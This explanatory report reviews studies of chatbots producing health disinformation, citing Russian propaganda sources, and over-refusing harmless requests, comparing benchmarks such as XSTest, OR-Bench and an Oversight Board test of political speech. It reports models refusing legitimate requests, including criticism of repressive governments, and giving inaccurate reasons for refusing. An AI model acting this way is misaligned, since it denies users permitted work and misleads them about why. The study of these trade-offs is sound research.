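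The 90 requests came from a test that Menz and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in the medical journal BMJ in 2024. Modi and colleagues could therefore use the direct requests to compare five of their six products with earlier versions.

| Product in 2025 | Model in 2023 | Direct requests in 2023 | Model in 2025 | Direct requests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 2 | No disinformation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 |
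| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Some disinformation | GPT-5.1 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini (formerly Bard) | PaLM 2 | Some disinformation | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0 of 30 |
| Copilot | GPT-4 | No disinformation | GPT-5 | 14 of 30 |
| Meta AI | Llama 2 | Some disinformation | Llama 4 | 14 of 30 |

Copilot is a Microsoft product built on OpenAI's models. In 2023 Copilot and ChatGPT both used GPT-4, yet Copilot rejected the direct requests and ChatGPT did not. Unless the two companies were running different versions of GPT-4, the difference must have come from what Microsoft added to the model. By late 2025 the pattern had reversed. This comparison is harder to interpret because ChatGPT used GPT-5.1 and Copilot used GPT-5, and OpenAI may have retrained the newer model to be more careful.

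Copilot may not have become steadily worse. According to the results section of the 2026 paper, it rejected every direct request in 2023, but the introduction lists it among the products that frequently produced disinformation that year. Menz and colleagues repeated their test, as their title states, so both descriptions may be true of different dates. If so, Copilot's safeguards were already unstable in 2023.

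In two of the other comparisons, the product changed as well as the model. The 2023 team reached Claude 2 through Poe, an app that offers many companies' models, and Llama 2 through the website HuggingChat. Meta's own app may have safeguards that HuggingChat lacked, or the reverse.

All five products ran much more capable models in 2025 than in 2023, but their results on direct requests did not all move in the same direction. Two products improved, one got worse, one was still at zero and one still failed.

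### When chatbots stopped declining to answer

A chatbot can also give false information to someone who only asked a question. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits the ten leading chatbots for this every year, using false claims that are in the news. The technology site The Decoder reported the results of the August 2025 audit alongside those from a year earlier:

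| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked it (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

Users got 31 fewer non-answers, 17 more falsehoods and 14 more corrections per 100 questions. Headlines about chatbots becoming twice as likely to spread false information omit the increase in corrections.

Part of the rise in falsehoods comes from answering more questions. In 2024 the chatbots gave a false answer to 18 of every 69 questions they answered, or 26%. If they had answered everything in 2025 with the same accuracy, 26% of all responses would have been false. The actual figure was 35%, so answering more questions accounts for only about half of the 17-point rise. The questions that chatbots declined in 2024 may have been the hardest, in which case answering them would explain more of the rise. The false claims used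 in the tests also change from year to year, and the 2025 set may have been harder.

NewsGuard attributes the drop in non-answers to web search. After companies added live search to their chatbots, the chatbots stopped declining questions about recent events and started to draw on unreliable pages. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that many of the old non-answers had little to do with caution. A model without search has no information about events after its training, so it may decline a question about this week's news because it cannot answer. Search removes that limitation, so some of the fall from 31% to zero was probably a gain in capability, and willingness probably changed less than the figures suggest.

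In August 2025, Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims in 57% of cases, Perplexity in 47%, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot in 40%, Copilot and Mistral's in 37%, Gemini in 17% and Claude in 10%. The exact percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which implies about 30 prompts per chatbot, so Claude and Gemini were probably two answers apart. Perplexity had debunked every claim in August 2024, a change too large to be explained by a few answers.

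NewsGuard's audit mainly measures whether a chatbot repeats a falsehood that is already circulating, so it can rank chatbots very differently from a test of whether they write falsehoods on request. ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of cases in August 2025, but that November it wrote no disinformation when Modi and colleagues asked for it. Gemini did well in NewsGuard's audit but wrote disinformation for nearly all of their indirect requests. OpenAI may have improved ChatGPT in the three months between the tests, but the tests also measure different kinds of failure. A chatbot that repeats a false claim has usually failed to recognise it as false, and training it to refuse malicious requests won't help when the user's question is innocent.

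### Russian sources in search results and training data

Research on Russian propaganda shows in more detail what search contributes. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge amounts of propaganda, apparently so that AI systems will pick it up. In a NewsGuard audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites directly in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

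The Pravda network looks much less important in a study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Its researchers asked four chatbots 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election in Latvian, Russian and English, and collected 18,263 responses over ten weeks. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), a summary on an Estonian blog about propaganda, reports that the network supplied only 1% of the references to hostile sources. The chatbots relied far more on openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik, and most of all on bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives.

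These two results are compatible. Sadeghi and Blachez asked about claims that the Pravda network was promoting. Few other websites may discuss an obscure false claim, whereas many cover a national election. Neither figure is the general rate at which chatbots pass on Russian propaganda.

In the Latvian study, Gemini cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced in 57.5% of its responses in Russian, and Claude did so in 41.4%. The share was much lower for OpenAI's search service (16.8%) and Google AI (20%). All four had access to the same web, so most of the difference must come from how each product searches and chooses its sources. The gap between Gemini and Google AI is especially strong evidence of this because Google makes both.

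Shortly before the election, during the study, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet. The researchers think Anthropic may have changed the search or the filtering. They noticed the drop only because they kept asking for ten weeks. A test lasting a few days, like the one by Modi and colleagues, would have shown Claude's behaviour only before the drop or only after it.

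The language of the question mattered more than the product. Across the four products, 34.6% of responses in Russian cited a hostile source, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. The likely cause is the kind of material that exists in Russian. In a similar study of Sweden's election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian responses but in under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. Khan and colleagues found that chatbots were less careful with requests in Urdu and Nepali, but if carelessness in minority languages were the cause here, the Arabic and Somali figures would probably be high too.

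An answer that cites a hostile source can still be accurate, and most of the responses that the researchers could check were. Claude, for instance, took a description of Latvia's electoral system from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian official sources have the same information. The researchers worry more that chatbots make such sources look credible. Only 5.4% of the responses that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

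A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, produced nearly the opposite ranking. It found pro-Kremlin narratives or links to relevant sources in 18% of responses. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, reports that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek cited propaganda outlets more often than Gemini did. The language of the question made little difference. The rankings could differ because the tests asked different questions or because the products changed, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

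Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through training data as well as through search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab that investigates disinformation, reports finding material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Switching off search would not remove anything a model had already learned from such material.

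The Institute of the Estonian Language tested models in this way, without search or other tools. Its benchmark has 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives, asked in three languages and with neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reported that Claude models took the top places among the 60 tested in June 2026, led by Claude Fable 5 with an overall score of 95.2. Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) reported that all four Mistral models in the benchmark were likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers.

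A Claude model was the judge, so Claude's high scores deserve some suspicion, although disinformation experts from Propastop validated the judging. Mistral's low scores are harder to dismiss because its chatbot had also repeated false claims in 37% of cases in both of NewsGuard's audits. The Estonian result suggests that poor search results don't fully explain why it repeats them.

A test of a model may reveal little about the product, as Claude's results show. Claude models did best at rejecting Russian narratives in the Estonian test, which left out search, yet the Claude product cited hostile sources in 41.4% of its Russian responses about Latvia. Recognising propaganda and choosing good sources are separate abilities, and the second depends partly on the search system.

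The institute publishes its data on its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, where propaganda resistance is one of six benchmarks. The leaderboard's overall score averages whichever benchmarks a model has been tested on, including ones on Estonian idioms and trivia, so the separate propaganda score is more useful to readers interested in propaganda.

### Requests to criticise governments

All the tests above count false or hostile content as the failure, so a chatbot that refused everything would pass most of them. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, looked instead for refusals of legitimate political speech. For its 2026 paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities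 (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

The researchers deliberately tested the models without most of the other parts of a chatbot product. They used APIs from Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, turned off the optional content filters, and gave every model the same short system prompt telling it to follow instructions exactly. They sent the requests in March 2026, in English, from an address in Australia. The results come much closer to isolating the model's own behavior, but they don't show what users of the chatbots would have seen.

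On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. A neutral or flattering flyer or poem also counted as a refusal.

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
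| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

The averages also include Claude Opus 4.1, which refused about 55% of requests even for the permissive places, and GPT-5 mini, which refused about 31%. For the overall average to reach 34%, these two must have refused roughly two-thirds of requests about the restrictive places between them. (The GPT-5 mini figure assumes that a table in the Board's report has some model names in the wrong order, since its numbers otherwise contradict the text.)

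Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote no health disinformation for Modi and colleagues, also refused 59% of requests to criticise repressive governments, so at least some of its caution blocks legitimate speech. GPT-5.2 refused at a moderate rate that hardly varied with the type of government. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote almost anything about democratic governments and were selective only about repressive ones.

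These differences remained when the cloud filters were off and the system prompt was held constant, so they most likely come from the models' training. The Board's researchers can't tell whether the cause was the models' training text or developers' later decisions, but they suspect both. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the findings and got no immediate replies, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

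The laws may matter less than the averages suggest. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the permissive ones, but with only ten places, the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Across the models, 45% of requests about China were refused, according to AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*. Perhaps the models treat anything connected with China as sensitive, whatever the local law.

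Refusals also depended on the task, so it is hard to call a model simply cautious or permissive. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick but was among the models most reluctant to give a yes-or-no opinion on a government. Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models almost never withheld an opinion. On average, models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. When the researchers asked for arguments or satire in favour of violence against the authorities, the models refused over 90% of the time for both groups.

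The stated reasons for refusing were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and wrote in one refusal that it couldn't make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

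## Benchmarks that pair harmless requests with harmful ones

The Oversight Board looked for over-refusal in political speech. Other researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) to look for it across many topics. These benchmarks need harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on harmless prompts alone.

Testing many models on both kinds of prompt also helps show whether a model has to refuse more harmless requests in order to refuse more harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a strong trade-off of this kind across 32 models, but *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost none across 21.

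### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so the harmless prompts in these benchmarks have to resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running computer program. Others ask about violence in a video game, a historical atrocity or the private details of a fictional character.

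The researchers then changed as few words as possible to make 200 clearly unsafe prompts. The Python example, for instance, becomes a prompt about killing a person. A model that responds only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts alike, while a model that distinguishes their meanings will answer the harmless one and refuse the unsafe one.

In late 2023, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Meta stopped recommending that system prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised the refusals. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a system prompt that told it to be careful reduced its unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe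 prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

GPT-4 did well on both kinds of prompt, despite the apparent trade-off in these results. It fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, mostly ones about fictional characters' private details, and refused all but one of the unsafe prompts.

Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to models' excessive sensitivity to particular words. The refusals they collected support this explanation. For example, Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a video game but still refused to answer on the grounds that killing is wrong. Newer models refuse few of XSTest's safe prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of them and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%.

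### Eighty thousand prompts made from harmful ones

Cui and colleagues wanted a larger and harder test, so they had language models write the prompts. They used Mixtral, an open model with few restrictions, to generate 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy and deception. Mixtral then rewrote each request as five prompts that should be harmless but still likely to be refused. One example given to Mixtral turns a question about breaking into a house into a question from someone who has lost their own keys.

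Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they flagged a prompt, a lightly restricted Mistral model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the benchmark if the first three models judged the answer safe. "Harmless" in OR-Bench therefore means roughly that a safe and useful answer is possible. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts and a separate set of 600 harmful ones, which the researchers call toxic.

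Cui and colleagues also made a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, chosen from those that at least three leading models had refused. They acknowledge that this set greatly exaggerates how often models over-refuse in normal use. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard set. The hard set can also change how models rank. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused more of the full set than Claude 3 Opus did (35%), but less of the hard set (57%). Claude 3 Opus was one of the models used to select the hard prompts, and the early GPT-3.5 Turbo was not.

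Some of the hard prompts may deserve a refusal. In a check against human labels, the three moderators passed 16% of the harmful prompts they saw and rejected 4% of the harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were still harmful. The moderators would pass 16 of these and 864 of the 900 harmless ones, and so the harmful share of the final set would be

16 ÷ (16 + 864) ≈ 1.8%,

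or about 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues say the starting share was actually below 10%, which would lower this number. But a hard set selected by refusals is where the mislabelled prompts would collect, and it needs only about 1,000. In the deception category, for instance, one supposedly harmless prompt asks for misleading information about marginalised communities that the user "should be aware of". A cautious model could reasonably read this as a request for disinformation.

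Claude's high refusal rate also reflects a disagreement about what counts as harmless. The researchers tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator but dropped it because it labelled many more prompts as toxic. It agreed with Llama-3-70B on only 56% of prompts, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with each of the other two moderators on more than 80%. The benchmark instead used a vote of three models from rival companies to decide which prompts were harmless, and it counted Claude's refusals of those prompts as over-refusal, perhaps correctly.

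### A strong trade-off in 2024

Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by the share of toxic prompts they refused, and again by the share of hard harmless prompts they refused. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. They conclude that for most models, greater safety comes with more refusals of harmless prompts.

Successive releases from the same developer often moved along this trade-off:

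| Earlier and later model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 to January 2024 | 57.4% → 12.7% | 5.3% → 37.9% |
| Llama-2-70B to Llama-3.1-70B | 96.0% → 3.0% | 0.3% → 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro | 9.7% → 88.0% | 21.3% → 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.4% → 43.8% | 0.3% → 3.0% |

OpenAI and Meta made their models more permissive, so the models refused fewer harmless requests but answered more harmful ones. Google made its model stricter, with the opposite result. The size of the tradeoff varied a lot. Anthropic cut over-refusal by half, while safety fell by less than three percentage points.

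The same pattern appears in the deception category, which covers the spread of false information. Llama-3.1-70B refused only 2.8% of the hard harmless prompts but also only 59% of the toxic ones. Claude 3 Opus refused 98.8% of the harmless prompts and every toxic one. GPT-4 Turbo did much better than this trade-off would predict, refusing 13.4% of the harmless prompts and 97.7% of the toxic ones.

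Comparisons between models can't show what causes the trade-off, because the models differ in many ways. Cui and colleagues came closer by giving four models a system prompt that told them to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. Several methods of defending models against misuse had similar side effects.

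### Almost no relationship in 2026

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two benchmarks about social groups. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, so a model's over-refusal rate was almost useless for predicting how often it produced harmful content.

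Five models show how varied the combinations were on OR-Bench:

| Model | Developer's base | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | United States | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | United Arab Emirates | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | China | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | China | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | India | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama, Falcon and DeepSeek fit the idea of a trade-off. Qwen made few errors of either kind, and Airavata made many of both.

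Airavata's refusals may partly reflect poor ability. The judge was instructed to count evasive responses as refusals, so a model that misunderstood the prompt could have looked cautious. Airavata's refusal rate also differed greatly between benchmarks, at 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but under 2% of XSTest's.

Over-refusal also varied by social group. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about minorities, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. Llama-3-8B refused a user who had only written about being proud to be Jewish. Harmful responses varied too. Airavata wrote harmful content in response to 9% of the hateful prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate. Al Hasan and Biswas, who adjusted their group comparisons for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, suspect that safety training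 has concentrated on the most publicly discussed groups.

### Families of models

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them. Across three generations of small Qwen models, over-refusal on ToxiGen stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. Llama models of similar size refused more in every generation, and both families almost never produced harmful content on that benchmark. The researchers conclude that post-training matters more than a model's size or design.

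The evidence for stability is good for Qwen but weaker for Llama. Over-refusal on ToxiGen rose from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 17.1% for Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. On OR-Bench, it fell from 11.1% for Llama-3-8B to 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. With only three generations in each family, the results were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

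The conclusion about post-training is better supported. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter R1 model by further training a Qwen-2.5 model of that size on text from a larger DeepSeek model. Qwen-2.5-32B with Alibaba's own post-training produced harmful content for none of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, while DeepSeek's version did for 15.7%. Over-refusal was below 0.2% for both, so a developer can make a model much less safe without any visible gain in helpfulness on harmless requests.

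### Why the two studies disagree

Cui and colleagues compared refusals of harmless requests with refusals of harmful ones, so a trade-off gives a positive correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas instead compared over-refusal with compliance with harmful requests, which reverses the sign. On that measure, the difference to explain is between −0.89 for Cui and colleagues and −0.03 for Al Hasan and Biswas.

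A small part of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 results comes from the choice of statistic. The −0.03 is an ordinary correlation, which a single extreme model can distort, and Airavata is very extreme. Using ranks instead, as Cui and colleagues did, gives about −0.3 for the same 21 models, and keeping the ordinary correlation but leaving out Airavata gives about −0.4. With so few models, chance could easily produce values of this size. The published figure is compatible with any true correlation from about −0.45 to +0.4. The 2026 results therefore rule out a trade-off as strong as the one from 2024, but not a moderate one.

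Cui and colleagues chose the hard set's prompts because leading models had refused them, but this selection did not create the correlation. They also published refusal rates on all 80,000 prompts for 20 of their models, and the rank correlation between those rates and toxic refusals is still about 0.88. Al Hasan and Biswas evidently used the full set too, because their margins of error imply about that many harmless prompts. Choosing prompts this way does raise refusal rates. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports much higher rates on prompts selected for lying near a model's boundary between answering and refusing than on OR-Bench's general pool.

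The studies also measured different outcomes for toxic prompts. A model can respond to a request for a racist essay by explaining why the stereotype is false. Cui and colleagues would count that response as a failure to refuse, and Al Hasan and Biswas would count it as safe. Five models appear in both studies, so it is possible to see how much this matters:

| Model | Toxic prompts not refused, Cui and colleagues | Unsafe content, Al Hasan and Biswas | Over-refusal, Al Hasan and Biswas |
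|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 4.3% | 0.9% |

The difference in outcome is large. Most of the responses that weren't refusals were apparently safe, although the two studies used different judges, and judges disagree a good deal about borderline harm. But the five models rank in nearly the same order whether they are measured by refusals or by harmful content. The models that over-refused most also produced the least harmful content, so the trade-off appears among these five under either measure.

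That leaves the choice of models, which probably explains most of the gap. Seven of the 21 models clearly break the pattern. The three Qwen-2.5 models made each kind of error less than 1% of the time. Airavata, Jais, Baichuan2 and Teuken, most of them built for particular languages or regions, refused between 3% and 41% of harmless prompts and still produced harmful content for 9% to 15% of toxic ones. Among the other 14 models, the rank correlation is about −0.8, close to the 2024 result. Removing models because they don't fit proves nothing about the trade-off in general, but it does show which models the disagreement comes from. Cui and colleagues mainly tested models from Meta and the big commercial developers, and few of the models they tested were good at both tasks or bad at both.

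If Qwen-2.5 models often give safe answers to toxic prompts without refusing, they would look much less safe in a test that counts only refusals. The published harmful-compliance rates don't show how often this happens because they group refusals with safe answers.

The relationship is reversed on ToxiGen, where models that refused more harmless prompts also tended to comply with more harmful ones. The correlation across the 21 models is about +0.7, or +0.6 by rank. Airavata and Jais had the highest or nearly the highest refusal rates on harmless prompts, and they were also among the models that produced harmful content most often. A few weak models drive this result, since most of the others produced almost no harmful content, but refusing more did not make those weak models safer.

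### Newer models and health misinformation

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the OR-Bench method to health. Medical misinformation is one of the benchmark's seven categories. They collected 2,306 harmful prompts from older benchmarks and had Kimi-K2 write harmless versions of them. They kept the 31,920 versions that at least four of seven moderator models judged harmless, and tested 30 models.

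The hard set here consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the 30 models refused. This rule guarantees an average refusal rate of at least one-third, whatever the models are like, so the rates are useful only for comparing models with each other. (The actual average was 42%.)

| Model | Hard medical-misinformation prompts refused | All hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 81.1% |
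| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 70.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 46.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.9% | 32.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.2% | 41.4% |
| Meditron-7B (medical model) | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Claude, which had the highest over-refusal rates in OR-Bench, was near the middle here, and was less likely to refuse prompts about misinformation than those about biological or chemical harm. OpenAI's newer models had the highest over-refusal rates and also refused the largest number of toxic prompts. Models with low over-refusal generally refused fewer toxic prompts, and Zhang and colleagues report that almost no model combined few refusals of harmless prompts with many refusals of toxic ones. It is unsurprising that this trade-off appears here as well as in OR-Bench, since both tests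 count refusals of harmless and toxic prompts.

A model that often refuses harmless requests can still comply with harmful ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused 62% of the hard harmless prompts about medical misinformation, but Google's chatbot, which used the same model, wrote false health content for nearly all of the indirect requests from Modi and colleagues. The chatbot and the bare model may behave differently, however.

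Some of the "harmless" prompts in this benchmark are doubtful. Human annotators checked the categories of the original harmful prompts, but the moderators alone decided whether the rewritten ones were harmless. One rewritten prompt asks for a way to reinterpret the colours in skin images so that they support an illusory story about a skin growth. Fifteen models refused, understandably, since the prompt reads like a request to fabricate medical evidence. Another prompt, which 21 models refused, asks how a breathing specialist's claims influence the public's understanding of climate. Those refusals look like over-refusals of an awkwardly worded academic question.

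Zhang and colleagues found refusals by searching for typical phrases, which probably flagged some answers as refusals and missed some real refusals. They also had another model, Grok 4, judge whether each response contained at least a partial answer. GPT and Claude models did well on this measure despite their high refusal rates, which makes sense only if the phrase search counted some partial answers as refusals. Qwen-Max gave at least a partial answer about 70% of the time, so about 30% of its responses gave little or no direct help, although the phrase search found almost no refusals. Qwen-Max's real advantage over the other models is probably much smaller than the table shows.

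### A tendency with exceptions

Models with the same over-refusal rate can differ greatly in safety, which a law linking the two errors would not allow. In Cui and colleagues' own data, GPT-4 Turbo and the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo failed to refuse 3.5% of the toxic prompts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to refuse 37.9%. GPT-4 Turbo had helped to choose the harmless prompts, which may have lowered its refusal rate on them, but that can't explain a tenfold difference on the toxic ones.

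Tests of robot control gave a similar result. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot, using harmful instructions and matching harmless ones. The rank correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. The Claude, GPT-5 and better Gemini models had the fewest violations and generally did not refuse harmless instructions unusually often. But Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, compared with an average of 11.9%.

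The trade-off is therefore only a tendency. It appears most reliably when a developer or operator makes a given model more cautious by a crude method, such as adding a general warning to the system prompt. It appears less reliably across models with different training, because some developers have reduced both errors and others have controlled neither. The tendency was very strong among the leading models of 2023 and 2024, and the health results suggest that it had weakened but not disappeared by 2025.

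The correlation OR-Bench found across finished models can't establish that safety tuning causes persistent over-refusal, though researchers sometimes cite it as showing this. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological risks, does so, but it also cites a training method that reduced over-refusal without a loss of safety. Some developers now train models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing.

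### What developers report about their own models

Developers test for both errors before a release and describe the results in system cards. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But the outside testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long computer tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam.

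Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's figure covers ordinary sensitive topics, while Vals AI's questions fell in the areas where Fable's classifiers are strictest. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the latest versions. Any difference in how often the two products refuse therefore comes from the safeguards, not from a difference in ability.

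Anthropic has since loosened some of these safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August, within two months of launch, to reduce false alarms. It still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could help someone cause harm. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but said that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses and were more likely to act than those of Claude Opus 5. The company made the classifiers more cautious because the new model was better at hacking, so in this case greater capability led to more refusals through a decision about safeguards.

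The trade-off also appears in Anthropic's tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

According to *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs safety tests, including those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users because most use happens there. It measures capabilities at the highest setting, so a refusal rate and a capability score for the same OpenAI model may come from quite different settings.

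Such figures are a poor basis for ranking companies, because each company writes its own prompts, and one with harder prompts will look worse. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests only on their own models, and that changes in method often prevent comparison even with a company's own earlier cards. He suggests that the two companies test each other's models, and ideally Google's Gemini as well.

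Outside testers disagree on how to count Fable 5's refusals. The testing company Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers that Claude Opus 4.8 gives when Fable refuses. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test where Fable refuses 35% of the tasks, the stricter rule caps its score at 65%, however capable the model is.

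## Telling harmful from harmless, and readiness to refuse

When one model refuses more harmful requests than another, it may be better at recognising them, or it may just refuse more of everything. Conflicting results on the trade-off between safety and over-refusal are hard to interpret partly because refusal rates mix these two explanations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people detect faint signals, separates them. It uses a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests to calculate one number for how well the model tells them apart and another for how readily it refuses.

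The theory assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but some harmless requests look alarming and some harmful ones look innocent, so any threshold leads to some errors. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is its over-refusal rate. Discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c) are then

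d′ = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(80%) is about 0.84, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The conversion matters because a percentage point covers more distance on the curve near the extremes. A model's threshold has to move almost seven times as far to go from 95% to 99% as to go from 50% to 54%.

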